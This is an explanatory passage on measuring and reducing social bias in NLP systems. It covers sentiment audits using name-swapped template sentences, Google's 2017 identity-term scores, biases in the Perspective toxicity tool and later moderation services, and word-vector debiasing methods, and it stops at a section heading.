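Speer built a single tool as a warning, but Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, tested systems that other people had built for a competition. Fifty teams entered programs that read a tweet and estimated, from 0 to 1, how strongly its writer felt anger, fear, joy or sadness, or how positive the writer's mood was (valence). The teams made 219 submissions across these five tasks.

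The teams had to run their systems on a second set of sentences "of unknown origin". They learned its purpose only after the competition, so nobody could prepare for it. The set was the Equity Evaluation Corpus, 8,640 short sentences made from 11 templates. Seven templates contain an emotion word, as in "The conversation with Ebony was heartbreaking". The other four are neutral, as in "I saw Ebony in the market". The person in each sentence is a pronoun, a phrase such as "my sister" or "my brother", or one of 40 first names from the study by Caliskan and colleagues, half African-American and half European-American.

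To test for racial bias, Kiritchenko and Mohammad took each of the 144 combinations of template and emotion word and averaged a system's scores over the 20 African-American names, then over the 20 European-American names. This gave 144 differences per system. They then used a paired t-test, which checks whether the differences lean consistently in one direction:

t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √144)

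If a system's scores were 0.005 higher on average for one group, with a standard deviation of 0.01, t would be 0.005 / (0.01 / 12) = 6, far too high to be chance. The test can therefore detect very small differences if they are consistent. Kiritchenko and Mohammad ran the test 438 times, once for race and once for gender on each submission. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about 22 tests would have flagged a difference by chance even if every system were fair, so they divided the threshold by 438.

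The table shows how many submissions gave consistently higher scores to each group.

| task | African-American names higher | European-American names higher | no consistent difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| anger | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| fear | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| sadness | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| joy | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| valence | 4 | 29 | 3 |

Of the 219 submissions, 186 (85%) had a consistent racial difference. In 151 of them, the system rated the same sentence as angrier, more fearful, sadder, less joyful or less positive when it contained an African-American name. This direction would be expected from the WEAT results.

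For gender, 167 submissions (76%) consistently scored sentences about women and men differently, but the pattern was more mixed. More systems gave higher scores to sentences about women than to those about men for joy (25 against 8), valence (22 against 9) and anger (21 against 13). For fear, more gave higher scores to sentences about men (23 against 12), and for sadness the numbers were almost even. The results fit a stereotype of women as more emotional, but they don't show a general tendency to score sentences about women as more negative.

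### How large the differences were

Among the systems with a consistent difference, the average gap was less than 0.03, or 3% of the scale. For race, it was no more than 0.012. The largest gap for any pair of sentences was 0.34. It comes from the gender comparisons, though people often quote it alongside the results on race. In the racial comparisons for valence, no system's highest and lowest differences were more than 0.15 apart. The 0.34 and 0.15 figures are not directly comparable, because most of the gender differences compare just two sentences, while each racial difference is an average over 20 names per group, which hides extreme scores for single names.

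Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023), in *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, convert the 3% into star ratings from 1 to 5. This equals taking one star from 12 of every 100 reviews that mention a minority group, or changing three of every 100 from five stars to one. By the same arithmetic, a racial gap of 1% would take one star from about four reviews in 100. A company that tracks its average rating would barely notice. But if software automatically sends every message below a set score to a complaints team, even a small shift changes the outcome for messages close to the cut-off.

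A system with no consistent gender difference could still be unfair. On the four emotion tasks, such systems had average gaps of about 0.04 in each direction, roughly twice as large as those of the other systems. Changing "brother" to "sister" changed their scores a lot, but in no consistent direction. Most of them also did badly on the ordinary tweets. On the valence task, the 13 best systems had a narrower range of racial differences than the middling ones, but accurate systems could still be biased. Among the five best systems on each task, all had a consistent racial difference except one on anger and one on fear.

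The source of the differences is hard to identify because the teams used many combinations of vectors, word lists and training data. Kiritchenko and Mohammad trained a baseline system that learned only from which words appeared in the competition's rated tweets, with no word vectors or other outside resources. Its racial differences varied by less than 0.002 and ran in the opposite direction to those of most entries, with slightly higher valence for African-American names. This suggests that most of the racial difference in the other systems came from the resources the teams added. Pretrained vectors are one likely source, though nobody tested this by removing them from the winning entries.

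### What short template sentences can show

The paired sentences are identical except for the person, so a difference in score cannot come from what the sentence reports. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey of such tests, concludes that a gap on the Equity Evaluation Corpus must come from the model or the test itself. This is an advantage over the studies of tweets and newspapers, where a name and an unpleasant word may appear together because of an actual event.

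The test itself can still cause a gap in scores. All 144 racial comparisons use the same 40 names, so adding more sentences doesn't show how a tool would score other names. The two groups of names could also differ in rarity, age or social class, as they could in the WEAT. The reason for the gap makes little difference to someone called Lakisha whose messages get lower scores, but it matters to a developer, because a tool that marks down all rare names needs a different fix from one that marks down only Black names.

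The sentences are also much simpler than what people write. Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues (2025), in *BTC-SAM*, cite an earlier study in which small changes to the wording of templates considerably changed the measured bias, even though they were meant to preserve the meaning. They instead have a language model write the test sentences. A user names a type of bias and the groups to compare, and the model lists stereotypes about each group, writes sentences that use them, and swaps one group for another. It then paraphrases the sentences, and these paraphrases revealed biases in sentiment tools that the original versions had missed.

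This produces more natural sentences but gives researchers less control over them. The language model's first attempts were positive 78% to 93% of the time, so Kardkovács and colleagues had to ask for negative ones. They also told the model not to replace words for social groups with synonyms, but one of their examples changes "the Asian engineer" to "the Eastern technician". If a tool scores that sentence differently, the cause could be the group, the odd word choice or the change of job.

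### Other languages

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Beyond English*, adapted the templates to Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and German with the help of native speakers. They tested for gender bias in all four languages and for bias against ethnic minorities or immigrants in all but Chinese. The Spanish test compares first names that people associate with migrants to names they don't. The German and Japanese tests mostly compare a member of a minority to someone whose background isn't stated, for example by replacing "ihm" ("him") with "dem Türken" ("the Turk").

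The sentiment tools were trained on Amazon reviews in each language, using the customers' star ratings. Some were simple classifiers that used only the words in the reviews. Others started from BERT, which had already been trained on a large amount of ordinary text.

Both the simple tools and the BERT tools showed bias, but the simple ones showed more in every language. When a sentence mentioned a minority, the simple German tool tended to switch from the most positive rating to the most negative, and the simple Japanese tool from neutral to the most negative. The BERT tools made smaller and more varied changes. Tools in the other languages tended to be more biased than the English ones.

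A stereotype can therefore get into a sentiment tool without pretrained vectors, and in this case learning from more text at first made the problem smaller. A likely reason is that product reviews rarely mention minorities. If "Türken" appears in only a few reviews and most of them are bad, a simple classifier will treat the word itself as bad. A model that has seen the word in thousands of other contexts has more evidence of how it is used. The result differs from that of Kiritchenko and Mohammad, whose simple baseline showed almost no racial difference. The two studies used different types of training text and compared different words, so their results don't contradict each other.

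In the German and Japanese comparisons, part of the drop in score could come from mentioning any nationality at all. "The conversation with the Turk was irritating" mentions a nationality, while "the conversation with him was irritating" does not. Comparing "the Turk" with "the Swede" would separate this effect from that of the particular nationality.

Many languages have few rated reviews, so developers often train a multilingual model on English ones and use it directly in another language. In their second study, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that this usually produced more bias than training on reviews in the target language, and never much less. The increase usually came more from the multilingual text the model first learned from than from the English reviews. Whether gender bias favored men or women depended on the language and the model. On average, racial bias never went against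 the majority group. Compressed versions of the multilingual models, which companies use to save computing power, showed less racial bias but often more gender bias.

### Large language models as sentiment tools

Anyone can now ask a large language model to rate a text, without collecting reviews or training a classifier. In *No LLM is Free From Bias*, Kumar, Urlana and colleagues (2025) asked four small models to rate, from 1 to 100, the intensity of the emotion in each sentence of the Equity Evaluation Corpus.

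The racial pattern differed between models. Mistral-7B rated sentences with European-American names higher for every emotion, while Phi-3.5 rated sentences with African-American names slightly higher. Llama 3.1 8B rated sentences with African-American names higher for anger and fear and lower for joy, as most of the 2018 systems did. It also rated them lower for sadness, which most of the 2018 systems did not. All the models gave slightly higher ratings to sentences about women. Kumar and colleagues compared only averages and did not run the significance test used in 2018, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

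A language model may also have learned a lot about the person a name refers to. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from news articles and asked seven models whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral towards the person named. They did this in six languages, which gave nearly 25 million answers. If a sentence says that someone "has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict", the answer should be the same for every politician.

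Entropy measures how much a sentence's label varies with the name in it. It is 0 if the sentence gets the same label with every name and rises as the labels become more evenly mixed. It was above 0 for every model in every language. The models tended to give more positive labels to sentences naming politicians of the left and centre, and more negative ones to sentences naming those of the right and far right. This tendency was stronger in the larger versions of Llama 3 and Qwen than in the smaller ones.

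Elbouanani and colleagues then replaced each politician with an invented person of the same sex, age and country. The political differences largely disappeared, and the labels became slightly more accurate. A small difference remained between women's names (0.03 above average) and men's (0.01 below), and Russian and other non-Western names still got somewhat lower scores. In these models, the background suggested by a stranger's name affected scores much less than what the model had learned about a famous person. The study did not compare Black and White American first names, so it does not show whether the original finding still holds.

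A company's name can also change the score a text gets. Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto (2024), in *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models*, compare a language model's score for a financial text that names the company with its score for the same text without the name. They also use an economic model to work out how biased scores could distort stock prices if many investors relied on them.

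The largest recent audit of specialised tools, *Towards a more efficient bias detection in financial language models* (Hadj Kacem, Khanfir and Papadakis, 2026), also concerns finance. The researchers changed words for gender, race or physical characteristics in 16,969 sentences from financial news and statements, which gave 125,161 pairs. They counted how often the change altered a model's label of positive, negative or neutral. The table gives the results for changes to one characteristic at a time.

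| model | type | labels that changed |
|---|---|---|
| FinGPT | generative | 6.05% |
| FinMA | generative | 3.99% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | classifier | 0.60% |
| DistilRoBERTa | classifier | 0.60% |
| FinBERT | classifier | 0.58% |

The two generative models, both built on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, changed their labels roughly seven to ten times as often as the much smaller classifiers. This measure counts changes in either direction, so it does not show which group fared worse. A model whose labels change after any small edit would also score badly. Some replacements alter more than a person's identity, such as "CEO" to "Assistant" or "American" to "Chinese". In a sentence about tariffs, changing a company's nationality could reasonably change whether the news is good. The percentages are best read as a measure of how stable the labels are, and bias is only one possible reason for a change.

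Tests that look only for label changes can also miss preferences that another type of question reveals. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had six models that run on a user's own computer choose which of two first names should fill a gap in a sentence. Over 300,000 responses, the models had consistent preferences, which depended heavily on the sentence. Gender had the strongest influence, followed by age, the popularity of the name, and race. Since popularity mattered more than race, anyone repeating the name-swap tests on current models should use equally common names.

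## Why did commercial tools score "I'm gay" as negative?

In October 2017, Andrew Thompson was using Google's Cloud Natural Language API for a project and noticed scores that did not fit the texts. Thompson then tested simple sentences about religion and identity and reported the results in Motherboard. "I'm Christian" scored positive and "I'm a Sikh" scored higher, but "I'm a Jew" scored slightly negative. Sentences about being homosexual and about being a gay black woman also scored negative, while one about being a dog scored neutral.

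Other outlets soon published their own figures. The table combines figures from Engadget, PinkNews' *Google's new artificial intelligence bot thinks gay people are bad* (2017) and Mashable's *Google's AI has some seriously messed up opinions about homosexuality* (2017).

| text | Engadget | PinkNews | Mashable |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'm straight | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| I'm gay | −0.2 | | |
| I'm homosexual | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.5 ("a homosexual") |
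| I'm queer | | | −0.1 |
| gay people | | −0.2 | |
| gay bar | | −0.1 | |
| I'm black | | | −0.1 |
| white power | | | 0 |

The accounts give different scores for "I'm straight". Engadget's 0 is the right figure to compare with the −0.2 for "I'm gay", because both come from the same account. The difference between the accounts may be mostly rounding, since the scores were published to one decimal place and 0.04 and 0.06 would appear as 0 and 0.1. Engadget also says that Motherboard used a more detailed version of the tool than the free online demo.

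### Google's apology and later tests

Google apologised on the day the story appeared. Matsakis's *Google Is Sorry its Sentiment Analyzer is Biased* quotes a spokesperson who said the company would "correct this specific case" and was working on its models more generally. Some scores changed almost at once. When Mashable tried again, "I'm black" had risen from −0.1 to 0, but "I'm a jew" had fallen from −0.1 to −0.2. Indiatimes' *Google's AI Is Branding Jews & Homosexuals As Bad People* (2017) reported that Google seemed to have corrected the bias, but gave no scores.

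Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran a more systematic check in November 2019. They filled the template "I am a [group] [noun]" with words for nationality, religion, gender and sexuality, and sent the sentences to the sentiment tools of Google, Microsoft and Amazon. All three tools labelled every sentence neutral, and the results were similar in April 2020. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that passing such a simple test does not make a tool fair. A neutral label usually covers a range of scores, so a gap as small as that between 0 and −0.2 could also go unnoticed.

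Some evidence suggests that other gaps did survive. Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues, who worked at Google, tested a 2018 version of the company's sentiment tool in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (2020). They took 1,000 sentences from Reddit and replaced "he" or "she" with phrases such as "a deaf person". Several phrases that disability organisations recommend lowered the score. Google still offers sentiment scoring in the same product, according to *Analyzing Sentiment*, a Google Cloud guide for developers.

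### What outsiders could infer

Since Google would not explain how it had trained the tool, nobody outside the company could establish the cause. Thompson offered one clue about "I'm a Jew" from 2006, when researchers looked into why a Google search for "Jew" led first to an antisemitic site. They found that hate sites tended to write "Jew", whereas news sites were more likely to write "Jewish". If the tool's training text had the same split, the tool would have learned to associate "Jew" with the language of hate sites. Scoring "I'm Jewish" as well would help test this, but none of the 2017 articles gives that score.

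Thompson also found that people's first names were reliably neutral in Google's tool, unlike in the tool that Robyn Speer built from GloVe. The association between names and unpleasant words therefore cannot explain the score for "I'm gay" by itself. Google's tool may have handled names separately, or it may have learned from different material. (Ribeiro and colleagues later found that swapping one person's name for another in tweets to airlines changed Google's result 15.1% of the time, but they were not comparing ethnic groups.)

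The closest public parallel is a research model that Ribeiro and colleagues tested alongside the commercial ones, a version of BERT with further training on film reviews. It classed the template sentences as negative whenever the group was "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and as positive for "Asian" and "straight". The reviews were all either positive or negative, so the model had no good way to class a sentence as neutral. That explains why it classed the sentences as positive or negative, but not why it classed those with "gay" and "straight" differently.

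### Identity terms in comments labelled toxic

A better documented case is Perspective, a separate tool that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. It estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that readers will find a comment toxic, which Jigsaw defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Perspective made errors similar to those of the sentiment tool, and Jigsaw's researchers published data on how such errors arise. In their slides for a Data Council talk, a sentence announcing the opening of a gay and lesbian film festival scores 0.82, a statement that being transgender is separate from sexual orientation scores 0.52, and a plain definition of the word "Muslim" scores 0.46.

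Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the problem to the labels. They trained classifiers on 127,820 comments that people had labeled as toxic or not, taken from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

These two percentages also help estimate how often a comment containing the word was toxic. About 9.6% of the comments in the researchers' test set were toxic. If the same was true of the training comments, about 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic (3% × 9.6% / 0.5%). The last column of the table gives the same estimate for other identity terms. The results are approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

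| term | in toxic comments | in all comments | comments with the term that were toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

The labels may have been correct. People use "gay" as an insult, and readers are right to mark such comments as toxic. But Wikipedia's editors had few other reasons to use the word when arguing about articles, so the data contained few harmless examples.

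### How a classifier learns from skewed labels

Suppose a developer has 1,000 comments, of which 100 are toxic. Ten comments contain "gay", and six of those are toxic. Ten contain "tall", and one of those is toxic. One of the simplest classifiers, called naive Bayes, starts from the overall odds that a comment is toxic and multiplies them by a factor for each word:

factor = share of toxic comments with the word / share of other comments with the word

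The starting odds are 100 to 900, or 0.111. If "I", "am", "a" and "man" are equally common in both kinds of comment, their factors are 1 and only the remaining word matters:

- "I am a gay man": the factor is (6/100) / (4/900) = 13.5, the odds are 0.111 × 13.5 = 1.5, and the probability is 1.5 / 2.5 = 60%
- "I am a tall man": the factor is (1/100) / (9/900) = 1, the odds stay at 0.111, and the probability is 10%

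A website that hides every comment with a toxicity score above 50% would hide the sentence about the gay man. The classifier calculated correctly from its data, in which 60% of comments with "gay" were toxic, but it wrongly applies that rate to a sentence in which the word is harmless.

More advanced classifiers weigh all the words together, so if every toxic comment with "gay" also contains an obvious insult, training can attach most of the weight to the insult. But in a comment such as "that's so gay", no other word explains the toxic label. Dixon and colleagues used neural networks that can take context into account, but the networks still made the same error. With so few harmless examples of "gay" in the training data, treating the word itself as a sign of toxicity adds almost no training error.

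Short sentences are more likely to be misjudged because toxic comments also tend to be short. A friendly sentence such as "I am a gay man" resembles them in both its length and its use of the word "gay".

### Adding neutral examples

In the example with 1,000 comments, adding 50 harmless comments that contain "gay" fixes the problem. Six of the 60 comments with the word are then toxic, the same 10% as for "tall". The factor for "gay" falls from 13.5 to about 1.06, and "I am a gay man" gets a 10% probability of being toxic.

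Dixon and colleagues did this by adding 4,620 texts, an increase of less than 4%. They took the texts from Wikipedia articles, assuming that a published encyclopedia contains little abuse. They had 1,000 of the texts checked, and 99.5% were harmless. For each term with a skewed distribution, they added enough text to bring its toxic share down to the average, treating short and long comments separately. As a control, they trained other classifiers with 4,620 randomly chosen Wikipedia texts instead.

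The test consisted of 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic. The researchers put a range of identity terms into templates such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]". They then measured the false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless sentences that a classifier wrongly flags, for each term t and for the whole set, and added up the differences:

false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

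Suppose the overall rate is 10%, and the rates for three terms are 20%, 5% and 5%. The differences are 10, 5 and 5 points, which add up to 20. If a classifier had the same error rate for every term, the sum would be 0, even if that rate was high.

The table also gives the area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of accuracy. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

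| measure | original data | random texts added | balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| differences in false positives | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| differences in false negatives | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |

Balancing the data reduced the differences in false positives by 29%, while adding random text slightly increased them. This is good evidence that the skewed labels caused much of the error, because both sets of classifiers received the same amount of extra text and only its subject differed. Balancing barely changed accuracy on ordinary comments, and it did not make the classifiers more uneven in how much real abuse they missed.

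Most of the differences remained, however. The method also requires someone to list the right terms beforehand, and the templates test the same kind of terms that the researchers had balanced. To test classifiers on more realistic text, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues released a large set of real online comments with *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019).

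A developer can easily miss this sort of bias by checking accuracy one group at a time. Dixon and colleagues imagine a tool that gives higher scores to all comments with the word "short", toxic or not. Within that group, toxic comments still usually score higher than harmless ones, so the AUC is 0.93, the same as for comments with "tall". The AUC drops to 0.79 when the groups are combined, because many harmless comments with "short" now outscore toxic ones with "tall".

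Besides adding examples, another possible remedy is to train classifiers on pairs of sentences such as "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight". Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019) proposed this in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, where they found toxicity classifiers that labelled the first sentence toxic and the second non-toxic.

### Disability and nationality

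Hutchinson and colleagues found that Perspective made the same kind of error with disability. The table gives the scores for short self-descriptions, such as "I am a deaf person".

| speaker's description | toxicity |
|---|---|
| has a mental illness | 0.62 |
| deaf | 0.44 |
| blind | 0.39 |
| none, only "a person" | 0.08 |
| tall | 0.03 |

These short sentences make the effect look larger than it is in typical comments. In a long comment, many other words also affect the score. In the sentences from Reddit, replacing a pronoun with a recommended phrase for a disabled person raised the toxicity score by only 0.007 on average. Phrases that the guidelines advise against, such as "an insane person", raised it by 0.057. The effect also varied by type of disability.

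The researchers then looked at a set of comments that Jigsaw had released. Of the 4,889 that mentioned mental illness, 21% were labelled toxic, compared with 8% of the whole set. They also took equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments and looked for words that were unusually common when mental illness was mentioned. These included "homeless", "guns" and "drugs", along with "treatment" and "help". So even in this balanced sample, mentions of mental illness tended to appear alongside unpleasant topics. The researchers think this probably contributed to the scores, but they did not train a new model to test it.

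Journalists found similar gaps. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* describes a test of 198 phrases in English, French and German. Perspective gave "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" a 32% probability of being toxic. When "French man" replaced "Black woman", the probability was 3%. The two sentences differ in both race or nationality and sex, so comparing them cannot show how much each contributed.

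AlgorithmWatch's comparison between languages is more informative about the cause. A sentence in which someone tells a story "as a gay man" scored 30% in English, 71% in German and 5% in French. The meaning is the same, so the difference probably comes from the comments that Jigsaw used for each language. The word "Roma" did not raise the score much, but slurs for Roma people did. This also fits the explanation based on labels, because abusive writers who have a slur for a group have less need to use its ordinary name as an insult.

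### The dispute over missing names

Speer tried Perspective in 2017, a month after publishing the tutorial on building a biased sentiment tool. In ConceptNet's *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google*, Speer reported these probabilities:

| sentence | toxic |
|---|---|
| Hello, my name is Emily | 4% |
| Hello, my name is Shaniqua | 21% |
| Let's go get Italian food | 9% |
| Let's go get Mexican food | 29% |
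| Christianity is a major world religion | 37% |
| Islam is a major world religion | 66% |

Speer concluded that Perspective ran on word2vec and had inherited its stereotypes. The Perspective team disputed this, and in April 2018 Speer added a correction saying the tool did not literally build on word2vec. The team also said the tool had no inherent bias against non-White names. It said names such as "DeShawn" scored higher because they were missing from the model's vocabulary, and the model's handling of unknown words raised the score. Speer replied that all the typical White American names were in the vocabulary.

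The team's explanation is plausible and would be easy to test. If it is right, an invented name, or a rare name from a White family, should score about as high as "DeShawn". Neither side reported such a test. But missing vocabulary can hardly explain the results for "Mexican" and "Islam", which are common words. Even for names, a developer's choice of which ones are common enough to include affects some groups more than others, whether or not a stereotype is involved.

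According to Speer, Jigsaw then changed its online demo to label text below a certain score "not toxic", without fundamentally changing the model. Visitors to the demo would see less of the problem, but it would remain for websites that used the scores.

### What the errors do to users

The same score can cause different harms depending on how a website uses it. If software hides every comment that scores above 0.5, it hides "I am a person with mental illness" but not "I am a deaf person". With a limit of 0.4, it hides both. Disabled people are more likely than others to write about disability, so they lose more comments, and other readers see the subject mentioned less often. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which disabled people whose posts were wrongly removed began to censor themselves or left the platform.

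If human moderators review the comments instead, the score may affect how long each comment waits. Dixon and colleagues point out that harmless comments with "gay" could even be published sooner than others if a site holds all comments for review and starts with the high-scoring ones. If the site published everything in one batch, the bias might have no effect on the writers. Some sites show writers the score and suggest that they rephrase. Hutchinson and colleagues note that this could amount to telling people that the way they describe themselves is offensive.

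Jigsaw advised against removing comments automatically. *The New York Times*, one of Perspective's users, ran an experiment similar to AlgorithmWatch's and told its moderators about the results. Smaller sites may not have moderators. Perspective was also widely used, handling 500 million requests a day in 2021.

### Perspective's closure and the newest audits

Perspective will shut down at the end of December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind. Jigsaw offers users no help moving to another service.

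The alternatives have similar faults. Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024. The table shows how often each service flagged harmless text and missed hateful text. The Civil Comments dataset contains real online comments, and ToxiGen contains mostly machine-written sentences that express hatred without slurs.

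| service | harmless text flagged, Civil Comments | harmless text flagged, ToxiGen | hateful text missed, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

Google's moderation service is part of the same Natural Language API as the sentiment tool from 2017. On a set of 400 sentences about Jewish people, half of them harmless, it flagged 385. Perspective rarely flagged harmless text, but it missed three quarters of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen. Such differences come partly from each service's threshold for flagging text, since a stricter threshold catches more abuse but flags more harmless text.

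To isolate the effect of identity terms, Hartmann and colleagues swapped words for minorities with words for the corresponding majority. The word "gay" raised the hate score by 0.24 on average, while "LGBTQ+" raised it by 0.05. The effect varied by minority, and terms for Latino people often scored slightly lower than the word for White people. The researchers suspect that skewed training labels are the cause, as in the Wikipedia data. They could not inspect the companies' data, but in HateXplain, a public collection of posts used in such research, 85% of the sentences with neutral terms for minorities were labeled hate speech.

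In a sample of mistakes read for the audit, neutral sentences flagged because of an identity term made up 6% of Perspective's false positives, compared with 15% to 27% for the other services. Jigsaw's work on the problem may have helped, although the audit cannot show this. Relying on identity terms also leads to false negatives. All five services often missed hateful sentences that described a group indirectly or used words with pleasant associations, such as "lucky" and "health".

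Many companies now use language models to moderate text. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, an audit from June 2026, compares three such models with filters that developers use to clean training data. One filter removes any text that contains a word from a list of sexual words, whatever the context. Earlier research had found that such filters also remove harmless writing by gay people and sex educators. Agreement between the models' verdicts and this filter's ranged from 0.25 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This does not prove that the models react to single words, since some text with sexual words does break the rules.

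*Policy Over Purpose* (November 2026) tests language models on slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed. The models' agreement with human judgments was close to chance and often below it, and models built for moderation did not consistently do better than general ones. Results were weakest for language reclaimed within Black communities. Reclaimed slurs are a much harder test than "I'm gay", because a moderator has to work out who is speaking and to whom. Giving the models definitions of both the derogatory and reclaimed uses helped most of them recognise the context overall, but made them worse on the slur they had handled best.

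## What happens when the stereotyped direction is removed from the vectors?

Dixon and colleagues made toxicity classifiers fairer by adding training text. Developers who download finished word vectors can't easily do the same, because they would have to retrain them on billions of words. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed editing the finished vectors instead. A program can measure how far "nurse" lies along the direction from "he" to "she" and subtract that part from the word's vector.

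### Finding the gender direction

A single pair of words gives an unreliable gender direction. "Man" can mean people in general, and it is a verb in "man the station", so the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" reflects more than gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore used ten pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male.

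They subtracted one vector from the other in each pair and ran a principal component analysis on the ten differences. This analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it along which the vectors vary most, and so on. In the word2vec vectors that Google trained on news, the first direction accounted for most of the variation, so they used it as the gender direction, g.

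They scaled g and all the word vectors to length 1, so the dot product w · g equals the cosine. Its absolute value averaged 0.08 across 327 occupations. If the vectors were spread evenly in all 300 dimensions, a random direction would give about 0.05, so the average occupation leans only moderately towards one gender, though extremes such as "homemaker" and "maestro" lean much more.

### Neutralise, equalise or soften

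Some words, such as "queen" and "grandmother", should keep their gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to pick out 218 such words from a list of 26,377. They then trained a classifier to find more among the 3 million words in the file, which brought the total to 6,449. They treated every other word as neutral.

Neutralising subtracts the gender part of each neutral word and rescales the result to a length of 1:

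w_g = (w · g) × g

w′ = (w − w_g) / |w − w_g|

Removing the gender component from neutral words does not yet place them at equal distances from "female" and "male", because those two words also differ in other ways. Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, the first for gender, and "female" is (0.6, 0.8) and "male" is (0.28, 0.96). (Both words lie on the female side here, as they do in the Google vectors, perhaps because of phrases like "male nurse".) A neutralised word at (0, 1) has a cosine of 0.80 with "female" and 0.96 with "male".

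Equalising fixes this by giving both words in a pair the same values outside the gender direction and opposite values along it. If μ is the average of the pair, μ_g is its gender part and ν is μ − μ_g, each word becomes:

w′ = ν + √(1 − |ν|²) × (w_g − μ_g) / |w_g − μ_g|

In the example, μ is (0.44, 0.88) and ν is (0, 0.88). "Female" moves to (0.475, 0.88) and "male" to (−0.475, 0.88), and the neutral word now has a cosine of 0.88 with both.

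Neutralising and equalising together make up hard debiasing. It has a cost, because "to grandfather" also means to exempt someone from a new rule, and equalising "grandfather" with "grandmother" removes that difference. Soft debiasing is a compromise. It looks for one matrix T that transforms the whole space and makes this as small as possible:

|(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW|² + λ × |(TN)ᵀ(Tg)|²

W contains all the word vectors and N only the neutral ones. The first term measures how much the dot products between word vectors change, and the second measures how much gender remains in the neutral words. A large λ gives the same result as neutralising. Bolukbasi and colleagues set λ to 0.2.

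### What the first tests showed

To test the result, a program generated 150 analogies based on "she" and "he", and ten online workers judged each one. The share of analogies that most of the workers called stereotypes fell from 19% before debiasing to 6% after hard debiasing. Soft debiasing worked less well. On two standard tests of word similarity and one of ordinary analogies, no score changed by more than 0.4 points out of 100.

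Much of the fall in stereotyped analogies follows directly from the formulas for hard debiasing, which make the difference between any two neutral words perpendicular to the difference between "she" and "he". A pair like "nurse" and "surgeon" can therefore no longer score as a she–he analogy. The analogy test confirms that the procedure works as designed, but it can't show whether the stereotype survives elsewhere in the vectors.

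Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that it might, and called this indirect bias. They drew a line from "football" to "softball" and looked at which occupations lay closest to the softball end. The top five were "pitcher", "bookkeeper", "receptionist", "registered nurse" and "waitress". To estimate how much of the similarity between two words comes from gender, they calculated:

β(w, v) = (w · v − cosine of w and v without their gender parts) / (w · v)

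Gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between the vectors for "receptionist" and "softball". After hard debiasing, the five words closest to the "softball" end of the softball-football axis were "pitcher", "infielder", "major leaguer", "bookkeeper" and "investigator". The researchers found this promising, but they had no independent measure of how much indirect bias there should be.

Later tests also cast some doubt on the claim that hard debiasing does no damage. Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, applied the method to GloVe vectors they had trained on Wikipedia. On one standard test of word similarity, the correlation between the vectors' scores and human judgments fell from 0.637 to 0.537. When they instead removed the gender direction from every word, with no list of exceptions and no equalising, it fell only to 0.627.

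The simple projection reduced stereotypes about as well as hard debiasing. On the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) for career and family, the effect size fell from 1.623 to 1.221 with hard debiasing and to 1.233 with the simple projection, both of which are still large.

Dev and Phillips also tried changing the text before training, randomly swapping words such as "he" and "she" half the time. The effect size fell slightly further, to 1.164. However, they did not swap first names, and the occupations closest to male names then matched those closest to female names less closely than in the original vectors.

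### Confining gender to one number

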